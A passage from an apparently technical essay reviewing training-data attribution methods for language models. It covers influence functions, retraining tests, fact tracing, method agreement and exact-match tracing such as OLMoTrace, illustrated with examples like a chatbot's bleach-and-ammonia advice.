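The derivation also doesn't account for a second training stage. It reweights one example in the average loss that training minimised. After fine-tuning, the parameters are at best near the minimum of the *fine-tuning* loss. A pretraining document isn't part of that loss, so removing it changes only where fine-tuning starts.

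The classical derivation assumes that the fine-tuning loss has a single minimum and that training fully converges to it. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning would produce the same model whatever the pretraining data had been, so every pretraining document would have exactly zero effect on the finished chatbot. That can't be right for a model that learned to write in pretraining. Pretraining data still affects the chatbot only because fine-tuning stops before it converges and its loss has many minima.

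One way around this is to compute the scores on the pretrained model, as Grosse and colleagues did for the reply about being shut down, but the scores then describe a model that didn't write the reply. Another is to carry the derivative back through both stages of training, which the developer can do only with records of both. Even then, in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it wrote itself. Without a given pretraining document, it would have written somewhat different text and so trained on different data. Anyone making the causal claim has to decide whether to keep that text fixed or have the changed model write new text.

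### Groups and sums

The problem with the 50 documents comes from removing them one at a time, so the obvious remedy is to attribute behaviour to groups. Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects and sensitivity to the randomness of retraining among the existing objections to the leave-one-out effect. But most methods only add up the scores of individual documents, and the sum can be too high or too low.

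The individual effects of the bridge documents add up to zero, but removing the whole group has the full effect. The opposite happens when an answer depends on a combination of examples. Suppose a model learns from one document that a chemist was born in a certain village, and from another that the village is in Norway. It combines the two to answer a question about the chemist's country of birth. Removing either document destroys the answer, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 100%, and the sum is twice the effect of removing both. Halpern illustrates the same two structures with a forest fire. In one version, either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start the fire, and in the other, both were necessary.

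Influence functions also become less reliable as the group of removed examples grows. When Bae and colleagues removed increasing fractions of the training data for one of their digit classifiers, the linearisation error rose sharply. The warm-start gap grew too, since a model retrained on much less data can reach a quite different solution. This is a problem for overdetermined behaviours, where large removals are needed.

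An investigator then has to choose the groups. If the 50 bridge documents come from ten websites with five documents each, grouping by website doesn't help, because removing any one site leaves 45 documents and removing nine still leaves five. A report organised by source would show no effect for any of the ten sites. Grouping by content would reveal the effect, but only if the investigator already suspects what the documents have in common.

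### The route through the model

A cause in the training data is also different from the mechanism that produces the output. When a user asks about the bridge, the model no longer has the documents and computes its answer from its parameters. It may have stored the date as a fact about that bridge, or it may be guessing from a pattern, such as most bridges in the region having opened around then. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that field, also covers influence functions and notes that they perform poorly in practice in their original form.

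An attribution score can't show whether a model's answer is a stored fact or a guess. Documents about other bridges might score highly because the model learned the pattern from them, or just because they share a phrase with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of the second possibility, where an example scores highly for a feature that merely tends to occur with the one under investigation. Conversely, a researcher who finds the part of the network that stores the date still doesn't know which documents the model learned it from.

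Including the mechanism in a causal model can change what counts as a cause. In the version of the forest fire where either the lightning or the match was enough, Halpern's 2015 definition makes the lightning only part of a cause. When Halpern adds variables for how the fire started (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both), the lightning becomes a cause by itself, because without it the forest would still have burned but the fire would have started differently. Similarly, removing all 50 documents might leave a model that still gives the wrong date, now as a guess based on the pattern. The documents would then have affected how the model produced the error, but not whether it did. The mechanism can matter a great deal to a developer who wants to fix the error, because deleting the documents won't be enough.

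### What a retraining test can settle

Someone who defends the causal reading can accept nearly all of this, because every causal claim is relative to a description of the situation. Halpern and Pearl say so, and note that an event can count as a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. Halpern thinks this is an advantage. After a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer can blame the bend and a politician the drinking age, and each may learn something useful. On this view, an attribution score is an approximate causal claim about one stated intervention. It can be useful without being a complete explanation, and unlike most claims about history, it can be tested by experiment.

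The retraining test involves removing the documents the method pointed to, training the model again and seeing whether the behaviour changes. It is a good test as long as it matches the claim. Suppose a method ranks the bridge documents at the top and a developer removes the first ten, but the retrained model still gives the wrong date. This doesn't show that the method picked the wrong documents, since 40 copies remain. A negative result after a small removal can mean that the removed documents were irrelevant or that similar ones remained, and the test alone can't distinguish between the two.

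Adding documents tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, whereas removing them tests whether they are necessary. A developer could train on data with none of the 50, then put five back and train again. If the wrong date appears, those five were sufficient given the rest of the training data, which is close to what the NESS test requires. When a behaviour is overdetermined, documents can be sufficient for it even though removing them would not change it.

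Sindlinger and colleagues include a removal test in their study of influence functions. They pick a property such as a grammatical construction, train one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentence that has the property, and keep only test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. This shows that the removed sentences together mattered before anyone computes a score, but not how much any one sentence contributed. They acknowledge the idealised assumption that a model learns the property from particular examples. It may instead piece the property together from many indirect examples, in which case no filter can isolate the source.

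To support a causal claim with a removal test, the developer should train with several seeds both with and without the documents, and also remove an equally large set of random documents to see how much change comes from losing data at all. The claim has to state the behaviour and how the developer measures it, which documents it concerns, whether singly or together, and what would replace them. It also has to state when in training the change happens, what stays fixed afterwards, and whether the claim is about one particular model or the average over many runs. "Document 17 caused the wrong date" leaves out nearly all of this. A checkable claim would be, "If we replace these 50 documents with random ones before pretraining and repeat every later stage, the share of runs in which the model gives the wrong date falls from 95% to 5%."

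## How well the scores hold up in tests

An attribution method returns a ranked list of documents for the chatbot's advice about bleach and ammonia. Researchers have asked four different questions to decide whether a list like this is any good:

- Do the scores predict how the model will behave after retraining on different data?
- Do the top documents have the relevant property, such as giving advice about cleaning products?
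- Do the top documents support the answer, by stating or implying that the mixture works?
- Does a developer who uses the list to delete, add or rewrite data end up with a better model?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. BM25 might find every page that recommends the mixture, even if the model learned nothing from them. A gradient method might correctly pick out the general cleaning tips that made the model so confident, even though none of them mention ammonia.

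### Predicting retrained models

The usual test of prediction is the *linear datamodeling score*, which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK. As with datamodels, the researcher trains models on random subsets of the training set, often half of it each time, and measures the query's value for each model. For each subset, the researcher also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the measured values and these sums. With subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, measured values $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and attribution scores $a_i$, it is

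$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\,(f_1,\dots,f_m),\;\Big(\sum_{i\in S_1}a_i,\;\dots,\;\sum_{i\in S_m}a_i\Big)\Big)$$

Suppose four documents A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The sums for the subsets AB, AC, BD and CD are 4, 3, 0 and −1. If the four retrained models give the answer with probabilities in the same order, the linear datamodeling score is 1. If the models for AC and BD swap places in that order, the score falls to 0.8.

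This test can be uninformative when many documents repeat the same claim. With 50 copies of the wrong bridge date, a random half of the data would almost certainly contain at least five, so every retrained model would give the wrong date and there would be no differences between models to predict. The test also depends on every document's score, because each sum covers half the training set. A method that found the ten most important documents but gave random scores to the other million could do badly, even though it would meet the needs of a developer who reads only the top ten.

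Retraining a large model on many subsets also takes far too much compute, so researchers do it with small models or test the scores against something easier to compute. Deng and colleagues, for example, replay a single training run and skip one example at one step. They sort the errors of trajectory methods into three kinds. *Config-level* errors come from a formula that doesn't match how the developer trained the model, and the main one is the AdamW mismatch. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as linear extrapolation. *System-level* errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation exactly, and these were small.

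Correcting the formula for AdamW helped in every setting, but the final accuracy varied widely. When Deng and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a small image classifier at the highest learning rate, it rose from 0.015 to 0.09, which is still close to useless. The same classifier reached 0.79 when trained at a hundredth of that learning rate.

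An investigator would like to know in advance which of these situations applies. Deng and colleagues estimate the error for each example using only the original training run. The rank correlation between their estimates and the measured size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. These estimates could help an investigator decide which scores to ignore.

### Removing a property and searching for it

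In their removal test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on data with a certain property and another on data without it. They mainly asked whether influence functions could then find the sentences that carried the property. They trained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) with BM25.

Sindlinger and colleagues chose four grammatical patterns and tested each with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. For example, "the boy hurt himself" is correct, while "the boy hurt herself" is not. They used a parser to find training sentences that contained each pattern and filtered them out. In the models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering lowered accuracy to around chance or below for every pattern except the one in sentences like "there are few cars". They suspect that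 the filter missed some of those sentences.

For facts, they used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only facts whose entities appear together at least ten times in the training data, which left 601 for their general corpus and 3,221 for a second model trained on Wikipedia. They then filtered out every sentence they could find that named both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it alone.

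Filtering hurt the models' performance on facts much less than on grammar. The general model got 18.8% of its 601 facts right, or about 113, and the filtered model got only 52 of these wrong. The Wikipedia model got about 660 facts right, and its filtered counterpart got 261 of these wrong. Both filtered models therefore still got more than half of these facts right, even though nearly all the sentences that anyone would have named as their source had been removed. Some of these correct answers may be due to aliases that the filter missed, and others to lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple choice. The filtered models even got some facts right that the full models had got wrong. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, a model could choose "Prague" rather than "Warsaw" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

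Sindlinger and colleagues then searched a sample of five million sentences for the sources of what the full model had learned and the filtered model hadn't. They ranked the sentences by *influence contrast*, the score for the correct test sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property, for the models trained on the most data.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 compared with it |
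|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation ("not playing anymore") | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

BM25's perfect result for reflexives is unsurprising, since the two test sentences differ only in a word like "himself" and BM25 searches for that word. Its poor result for facts is partly an artefact of the influence contrast. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France scores about as high as one about Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, and someone investigating a real output usually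 has only one sentence to work with. Without the contrast, the influence methods did poorly on reflexives and on words that need a negation.

Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the best on facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. Many of the examples that the methods seemed to pick wrongly were at least related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

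The errors on facts are more worrying. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on normalisation, which gives a single name more weight when the text around it is very short. Other sentences had the right relation but the wrong entity, such as one about the capital of Germany.

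Even so, a sentence that names only one entity isn't necessarily a mistake. The filter also removed many of these sentences, so they may have contributed to the difference between the two models, but a sentence counts as correct in the precision figures only if it names both entities. The 35% figure is a fair measure of how often a reader would recognise the source of a fact, but it may understate how often the method found sentences that affected the model.

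Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models, a single architecture and only one seed for each amount of data. They trained every model from scratch, which gives some protection against a chance result. They also cite earlier work in which influence functions found more abstract connections in larger models, so the percentages might differ for a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

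### Support and influence in fact tracing

Researchers had been testing attribution on facts for several years before this, because it's easy to tell which documents state a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced *fact tracing*, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular claim. They looked for facts that a pretrained model didn't know and fine-tuned it on sentences stating them, so they knew where the model had learned each one. Each attribution method then ranked a small set of candidates that always included the right sentences.

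BM25 beat both TracIn and a method that compares the model's activations. Akyürek and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that BM25 benefits when the query and the training sentence share words. The second is *saturation*. A model that nearly knew a fact before fine-tuning learns little from the sentence that states it, which leaves little for gradient methods to detect. To reduce both problems, they built a second dataset from 5,000 invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The attribution methods were much more competitive on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

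BM25's advantage depends on wording. When *FASTTRACK* (2024) paraphrased the queries for the dataset of real facts, BM25's precision and recall both dropped sharply. TracIn was also sensitive to form. It missed supporting examples worded differently from the query and tended to pick sentences with the same word blanked out.

Chang and colleagues ran the test at a much larger scale and measured support and influence separately. For each of 5,415 facts, each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only two or three on average stated the fact. They measured support by the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first supporting sentence is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/10 if it is tenth, and so on.

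TRAK did far worse at fact tracing when it had to search more sentences. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per query, as in earlier work, but fell to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. TRAK had looked like a reasonable tool for the task largely because the earlier tests used a set of candidates that had already been narrowed down.

Chang and colleagues measured influence with a *tail-patch* test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaging over the top ten passages for each query. TrackStar did best on this test, while BM25 did best at finding passages that state the fact. Many of TrackStar's top passages supported the answer without stating the fact, by giving the model another example of a certain kind of relation, a common entity or a name.

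Chang and colleagues lean towards the view that TrackStar lost to BM25 because it measures something different, rather than because it failed. They describe a misalignment between the text that supports a fact and the text that influences the model's answer. A model might answer that a college is in the United States because its training data covers hundreds of American colleges, and the one page that states the fact may have contributed little. The facts that survived filtering in the study by Sindlinger and colleagues also suggest that models can often learn a fact without an explicit statement of it. The page that states the fact is still more useful to a user who wants to check whether the answer is true.

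But each test also favours the method that won it. TrackStar's gradient products approximate the effect of one more training step, which is what the tail-patch test measures. BM25 searches for the words of the fact, and the support test gives credit to sentences that contain the fact. Neither test shows what would have happened if the passage had been left out of training from the start. In the Wikipedia test, the sentences didn't come from the corpus Chang and colleagues had trained the model on, so that part of the study is better evidence of what the model could learn next than of where it had learned the fact.

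### Repetition, distractors and a fixable fault

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that some of the trouble with support comes from an ordinary fault in the methods. They note that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and that nobody can tell why because the benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks all at once. So they built a benchmark on which they could change one thing at a time.

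The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts. One task taught it made-up functions that always return the same value, and the other taught it arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. Each fact appeared in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. When a query concerned a fact with N documents, the researchers measured what share of those documents were among the N that the method ranked highest. With 50 facts in the training set, random guessing would find 2% of them, however many documents each fact had.

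In the function task, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, and less than 10% when it had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Every other gradient method stayed below 35%. Yu and colleagues also added *distractors*, documents in the same format as the queries but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's score dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC also got worse. On the sorting rules, no gradient method got above 32%. BM25 did well throughout because every function and rule had distinctive words, which Yu and colleagues count as a weakness of their benchmark.

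The better the model has learned a fact, the less the token that states it counts towards the document's score. This is because the gradient of the ordinary loss is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The factor $(1-p)$ falls from 0.5 when the probability is 50% to 0.01 when it is 99%. Akyürek and colleagues described a similar saturation, except that here the model did learn the fact from the document. The score then averages over the whole document, so irrelevant words outweigh what little signal is left.

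Yu and colleagues tried two remedies: using the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For plain gradient similarity on the function task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the share of correct documents was 1% with neither remedy, 30% with the top tokens alone, 35% with the log-odds loss alone and 100% with both. Averaged over all settings, the combination added between 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) and 72 (for gradient similarity).

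They also ran a retraining test on the real facts from the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts dropped, averaging over eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using both remedies increased the drop from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

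The same change to the loss made gradient methods better at finding supporting documents in one dataset and documents whose removal matters in another. This would be a strange coincidence if supporting documents had little to do with what the model learned, so at least some of the gap between support and influence must come from the methods. How much of the gap remains in pretraining is unclear, because Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and on the new benchmark they tested only single-token answers.

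### Whether different methods agree

If these methods all roughly measure the same thing, they should produce similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* by comparing 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters separately on each of five datasets, then compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

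Methods of different types mostly disagreed. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Among pairs of different types, only those matching a shared-word method with an embedding method exceeded 65%. The pattern hardly changed from model to model, so it is unlikely to be the result of one particular setup.

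Within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity predicted an influence function's pairwise choices well, even though the average correlation between their full rankings was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the overall ranking. But they fitted the prediction rule separately for each query, and it works just as well when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The two methods may therefore agree on some queries and contradict each other on others, which would also explain the near-zero average. Someone asking about a single output wouldn't know which case applied.

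This matters for large searches, which often narrow down the corpus with a method that takes little compute, then score what is left with one that takes more. Grosse and colleagues, for example, narrowed theirs down by shared words. If the two methods disagree, the first may discard documents that the second would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both from the same family, but their study doesn't show which family is right because they never retrained a model without the documents.

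### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

A developer may not mind which method is right as long as the ranking of training examples leads to good decisions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this for *abstention*, which is when a model responds that it can't answer a question. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples of four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. From each ranking, they selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, and did the same to random examples for comparison.

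Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable, no better than for random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the examples' weight by other amounts didn't help. Deletion could have had no effect because similar examples remained in the other 97.5% of the data, but that wouldn't explain why effects went the wrong way.

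Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each question and replaced its answer with a polite statement that the model couldn't answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the retrained model declined to answer.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples rewritten | Most encouraging rewritten | Most discouraging rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
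| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing the answers with ones that attempt the question made the models abstain less. On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with other ways of choosing examples, including TRAK, gradient similarity and the size of the loss. EK-FAC gave the largest lasting effects.

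They conclude that influence scores identify examples with a lot of "leverage", and that changing the weights fails to use it. This is plausible, but it's a much weaker claim than the scores are meant to support. Many of the selected examples were about unanswerable questions, and teaching a model to abstain on these will do more than teaching it to abstain on random ones. Rewriting also worked at both ends of the ranking, and choosing examples by the size of the score, regardless of sign, did about as well. The method found examples on the right subject but gave little reliable information about whether they had encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

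A smaller test on safety refusals showed the same thing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 (higher is safer). Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly discouraged it raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the supposedly encouraging examples as refusals raised the score slightly, to 0.859, but the model also refused many more harmless requests.

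Choosing which data to train on next also doesn't require a fully accurate history of the training run. When Deng and colleagues used their scores to select training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked as well as or better than using the entire run. The best number of steps to look ahead was smaller when the learning rate was high, because the error grows with both the number of steps and the learning rate.

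### Judging attribution by its use or by its explanations

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that decisions like these are how people should judge attribution. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers have to decide which text to use for pretraining, and common signals of quality often fail to predict which text will help.
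2. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, because the value of a document depends on what the model already knows.
3. If attribution reveals *why* some documents helped, developers can turn that property into a rule and apply it to new data without running attribution again.
4. Attribution is therefore worth its cost if such rules beat cheaper ways of choosing data, with the cost of discovering the rules included.

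The second step is important because it separates a document's past influence from its future usefulness. A document that taught a model something may be useless in the next round of training because the model has already learned it. Another may have contributed nothing so far because the model hadn't yet learned enough to benefit from it. Giving more weight to the documents that were most influential before is therefore a poor rule.

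Matlin and colleagues also distinguish what each kind of evidence can show. Attribution scores can indicate which data contributed, but not which data will be useful later. Reading the top documents can suggest an explanation without confirming that the model depends on it. Predicting unseen attribution scores is different from predicting the effect of changing the data. An experiment that changes the data can show that the change helps without confirming the reasoning behind it. An account of how the data shaped the model's internal computations wouldn't show a developer which data to choose next.

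Matlin and colleagues use the example of an earlier study of toxic text, in which removing the highest-scoring tenth of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%, while suppressing specific tokens cut it by a factor of four to ten. They note that even this result doesn't show that the token-suppression rule would work on another corpus or beat a low-compute classifier of toxic words. They report no experiments of their own, but say their position fails if rules derived from attribution can't beat simple filters on new data for the same total amount of computing.

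The comparisons that Matlin and colleagues propose are a sensible test for a developer who is about to train another model. They are less suitable for someone who wants to know why an existing model recommended mixing bleach and ammonia, because that person has no training run to improve. A filter that takes little compute could do better in every comparison without showing where the advice came from. Attribution could also identify the source correctly and still do worse than the filter, if the model had nothing more to learn from documents of that kind. The rewriting experiments also show that scores can be useful without being accurate, since the scores led to effective changes even though their predictions about deletion and doubling failed.

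Matlin and colleagues say that attribution's advantage over alternative methods is that it offers explanations. But judging attribution by explanations is difficult because people find them too easily. A reader shown "Buenos Aires, October 23." for a question about Argentina could think of a reason why it mattered, even though it may have ranked highly mainly because it was short. A researcher could test such an explanation by retraining the model twice, once without the high-scoring sentences that fit the explanation and once without equally high-scoring sentences that don't, and checking which model can no longer answer the question.

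## Explaining a single output by its training examples

When a chatbot recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, its answer comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read. A training example is a piece of text, which anyone can read. This is most of the appeal of explaining an output by showing people the examples behind it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The model learned to give this answer from its training data, so the examples that contributed most are part of the reason for it.
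2. People who can read the answer can also read the examples and judge how reliable they are.
3. People who find that the examples are wrong, out of date or meant as jokes have grounds for contesting the answer, and the developer has something specific to correct.
4. Showing people the top examples therefore explains the answer and helps them contest it.

Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a language model that outputs what looks like someone's home address. The model probably got the address from training text that contained it. An auditor would recognise that text immediately, and the developer could then delete it.

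The bleach advice is a harder case. Whether or not the law gives people a right to an explanation, they can reasonably expect any explanation they get to be true, understandable and useful for the decision they face. A list of 50,000 documents might be true, but nobody could make sense of it. A single alarming forum post would be easier to understand, though it might have had little to do with the answer. And someone about to follow the advice needs to know whether the mixture is safe, which is a question about chemistry. Finding out that the model learned the advice from a joke removes one reason to believe it, but doesn't show that it's false.

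### Whether an output has a few sources

The argument is strongest when an output comes from a few examples. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied how often this happens in four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most queries, the highest influence scores followed a power law, meaning that each time the score doubles, the number of training sequences that reach it falls by a constant factor. Very high scores are therefore rare, but they make up a large share of the total influence. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

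Because 1% of 5 million sequences is 50,000, the influence is less concentrated than it sounds. The individual scores were also small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted on their largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few got above 0.1, which multiplies the probability by about 1.1. Making an answer a million times more likely would take about 140 sequences with a score of 0.1, if their effects added up. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the work, places the number of examples behind an output somewhere between a handful and millions.

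The top examples look different for famous quotations. Grosse and colleagues tested six well-known passages, and the top sequences always contained the passage itself. Yet the top sequence for the opening of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. The training data presumably contains many copies of that line, so each one adds little, as with the 50 documents about the bridge. A low score can therefore be a sign that the model is reciting text it was trained on many times. Apart from quotations like these, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence.

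The number of sources also seems to depend on what the question is about. Berdoz and colleagues trained small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. They applied the tail-patch test to texts the models wrote, measuring how far the top-ranked passages moved a text's probability in either direction. For the Wikipedia model, BM25's top passage alone moved it by 159%, and using more of BM25's passages lowered the figure. For the literary model, the effect of their own method rose from 98% with one passage to 471% with twenty, while random passages moved the probability by about 43% to 54% regardless of how many were used. They conclude that a model usually picks up style from many passages. They also argue that open-ended text can mix facts, style and composition, so it may have no single true source.

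### Shared words, shared themes and word order

Even a short list of examples is useful only if people can see how the examples relate to the answer. In the 2023 study, how clear the connection was depended on the size of the model. One query was a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. The example Grosse and colleagues show for the smallest model is a legal text about the clips on an elevator, and the one for the largest is a worked calculation of how many friends each of four girls has. Another query was a reply that jokingly named Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The top 50 sequences for the smallest model all shared keywords with it, such as "Nickelback", while those for the largest were political satire, fake news and parodies.

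Grosse and colleagues found the same trend when they translated the query about being shut down into Korean and Turkish. The ten English sequences with the most influence on the original query had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models learn more than strings of words, but it makes the explanations harder to check. A reader can easily see that two texts share a phrase, but has to take it on trust that a satire about Brexit taught a model to joke about Canada. The published examples are also tidier than the raw rankings, because Grosse and colleagues mostly left out sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens. These often looked irrelevant, but Grosse and colleagues say they don't know whether such sequences are errors or real influences. They also note that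 their models were smaller than the one that wrote the replies, so the results might not carry over to it.

Influence was also surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Reworded versions had a strong influence as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less, and deleting everything about the presidency didn't reduce it further, so the remaining influence came only from seeing the name. Similarly, an English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence score of 0.116 for a translation query, but only 0.030 with the two languages swapped.

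They propose that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read and its upper layers represent the words it is about to predict, so learning a link in one direction doesn't automatically create it in the other. They add that influence functions describe the model only near its final parameters and could miss ways that training connects the two directions. If the effect is real, the model may have learned almost nothing about the presidency from a page that puts the name first.

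### Facts and reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers that require reasoning have different origins from answers that state a fact. They gave each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, including the model's working, and searched the top 500 for the answer itself.

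For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop on factual questions to the larger model being asked more obscure ones, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. The data did contain steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A search of part of the collection found them in documents that ranked outside the top 500.

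The top documents for maths questions often showed how to do that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, documents giving the method in code or formulas appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This pattern was mostly absent among the factual questions and among control questions that looked like the maths ones but needed no reasoning.

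The results on concentration are less straightforward. Individual documents usually had less influence on the maths answers than on the factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. But with the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on maths answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence across more documents. They also say the result could be noise, because the top document for the most concentrated maths question was unrelated to it.

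Another possible explanation for the main finding is that the models relied on rare pretraining documents that weren't in the sample of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because many of the answers were in the sample but didn't rank highly. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract small numbers. However, the study left out fine-tuning data, which could have taught the models to set out their working.

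If they are right, how much training examples can explain depends on the kind of output. When a model states a fact, the examples can sometimes show a person a page whose claim they can dispute. When it does a calculation, the explanation is that the model has seen many worked problems of the same kind, and someone who doubts the result would do better to check the working.

### What a top-ten list leaves out

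Suppose a system shows the ten highest-scoring documents for an answer. If 10 million documents have positive scores, and the score of the document at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-0.75}$, those ten account for about 1.7% of the total positive influence. I chose this curve for illustration, but it puts about 31% of the positive influence in the top 1% of documents, which is within the range that Grosse and colleagues measured.

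The list would also leave out documents that made the answer less likely. It might contain ten copies of one press release and omit a thousand documents with slightly lower scores that made the same point in different words. If the system searched only the pretraining data, the list couldn't include a fine-tuning example that trained the model to answer household questions confidently. These omissions don't make the ten documents wrong, but readers will naturally take them for the whole explanation unless the system labels the list as incomplete.

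### Influential, matching and supporting documents

Some systems that show people the "sources" of an answer look for documents that influenced it, some for documents that support it, and others for documents that contain its exact wording. For the bleach advice, a search for exact wording might find an advert for floor polish that contains the phrase "makes a good cleaning mixture". All three kinds of document could appear under the same heading.

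Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches for exact wording. It covers the full training data of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which for the largest model comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest possible matches.
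2. Keep the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the search terms.

The first step is fast because the system has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, it only has to check the entries next to where that piece would fall in the sorted list. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds. When a language model rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

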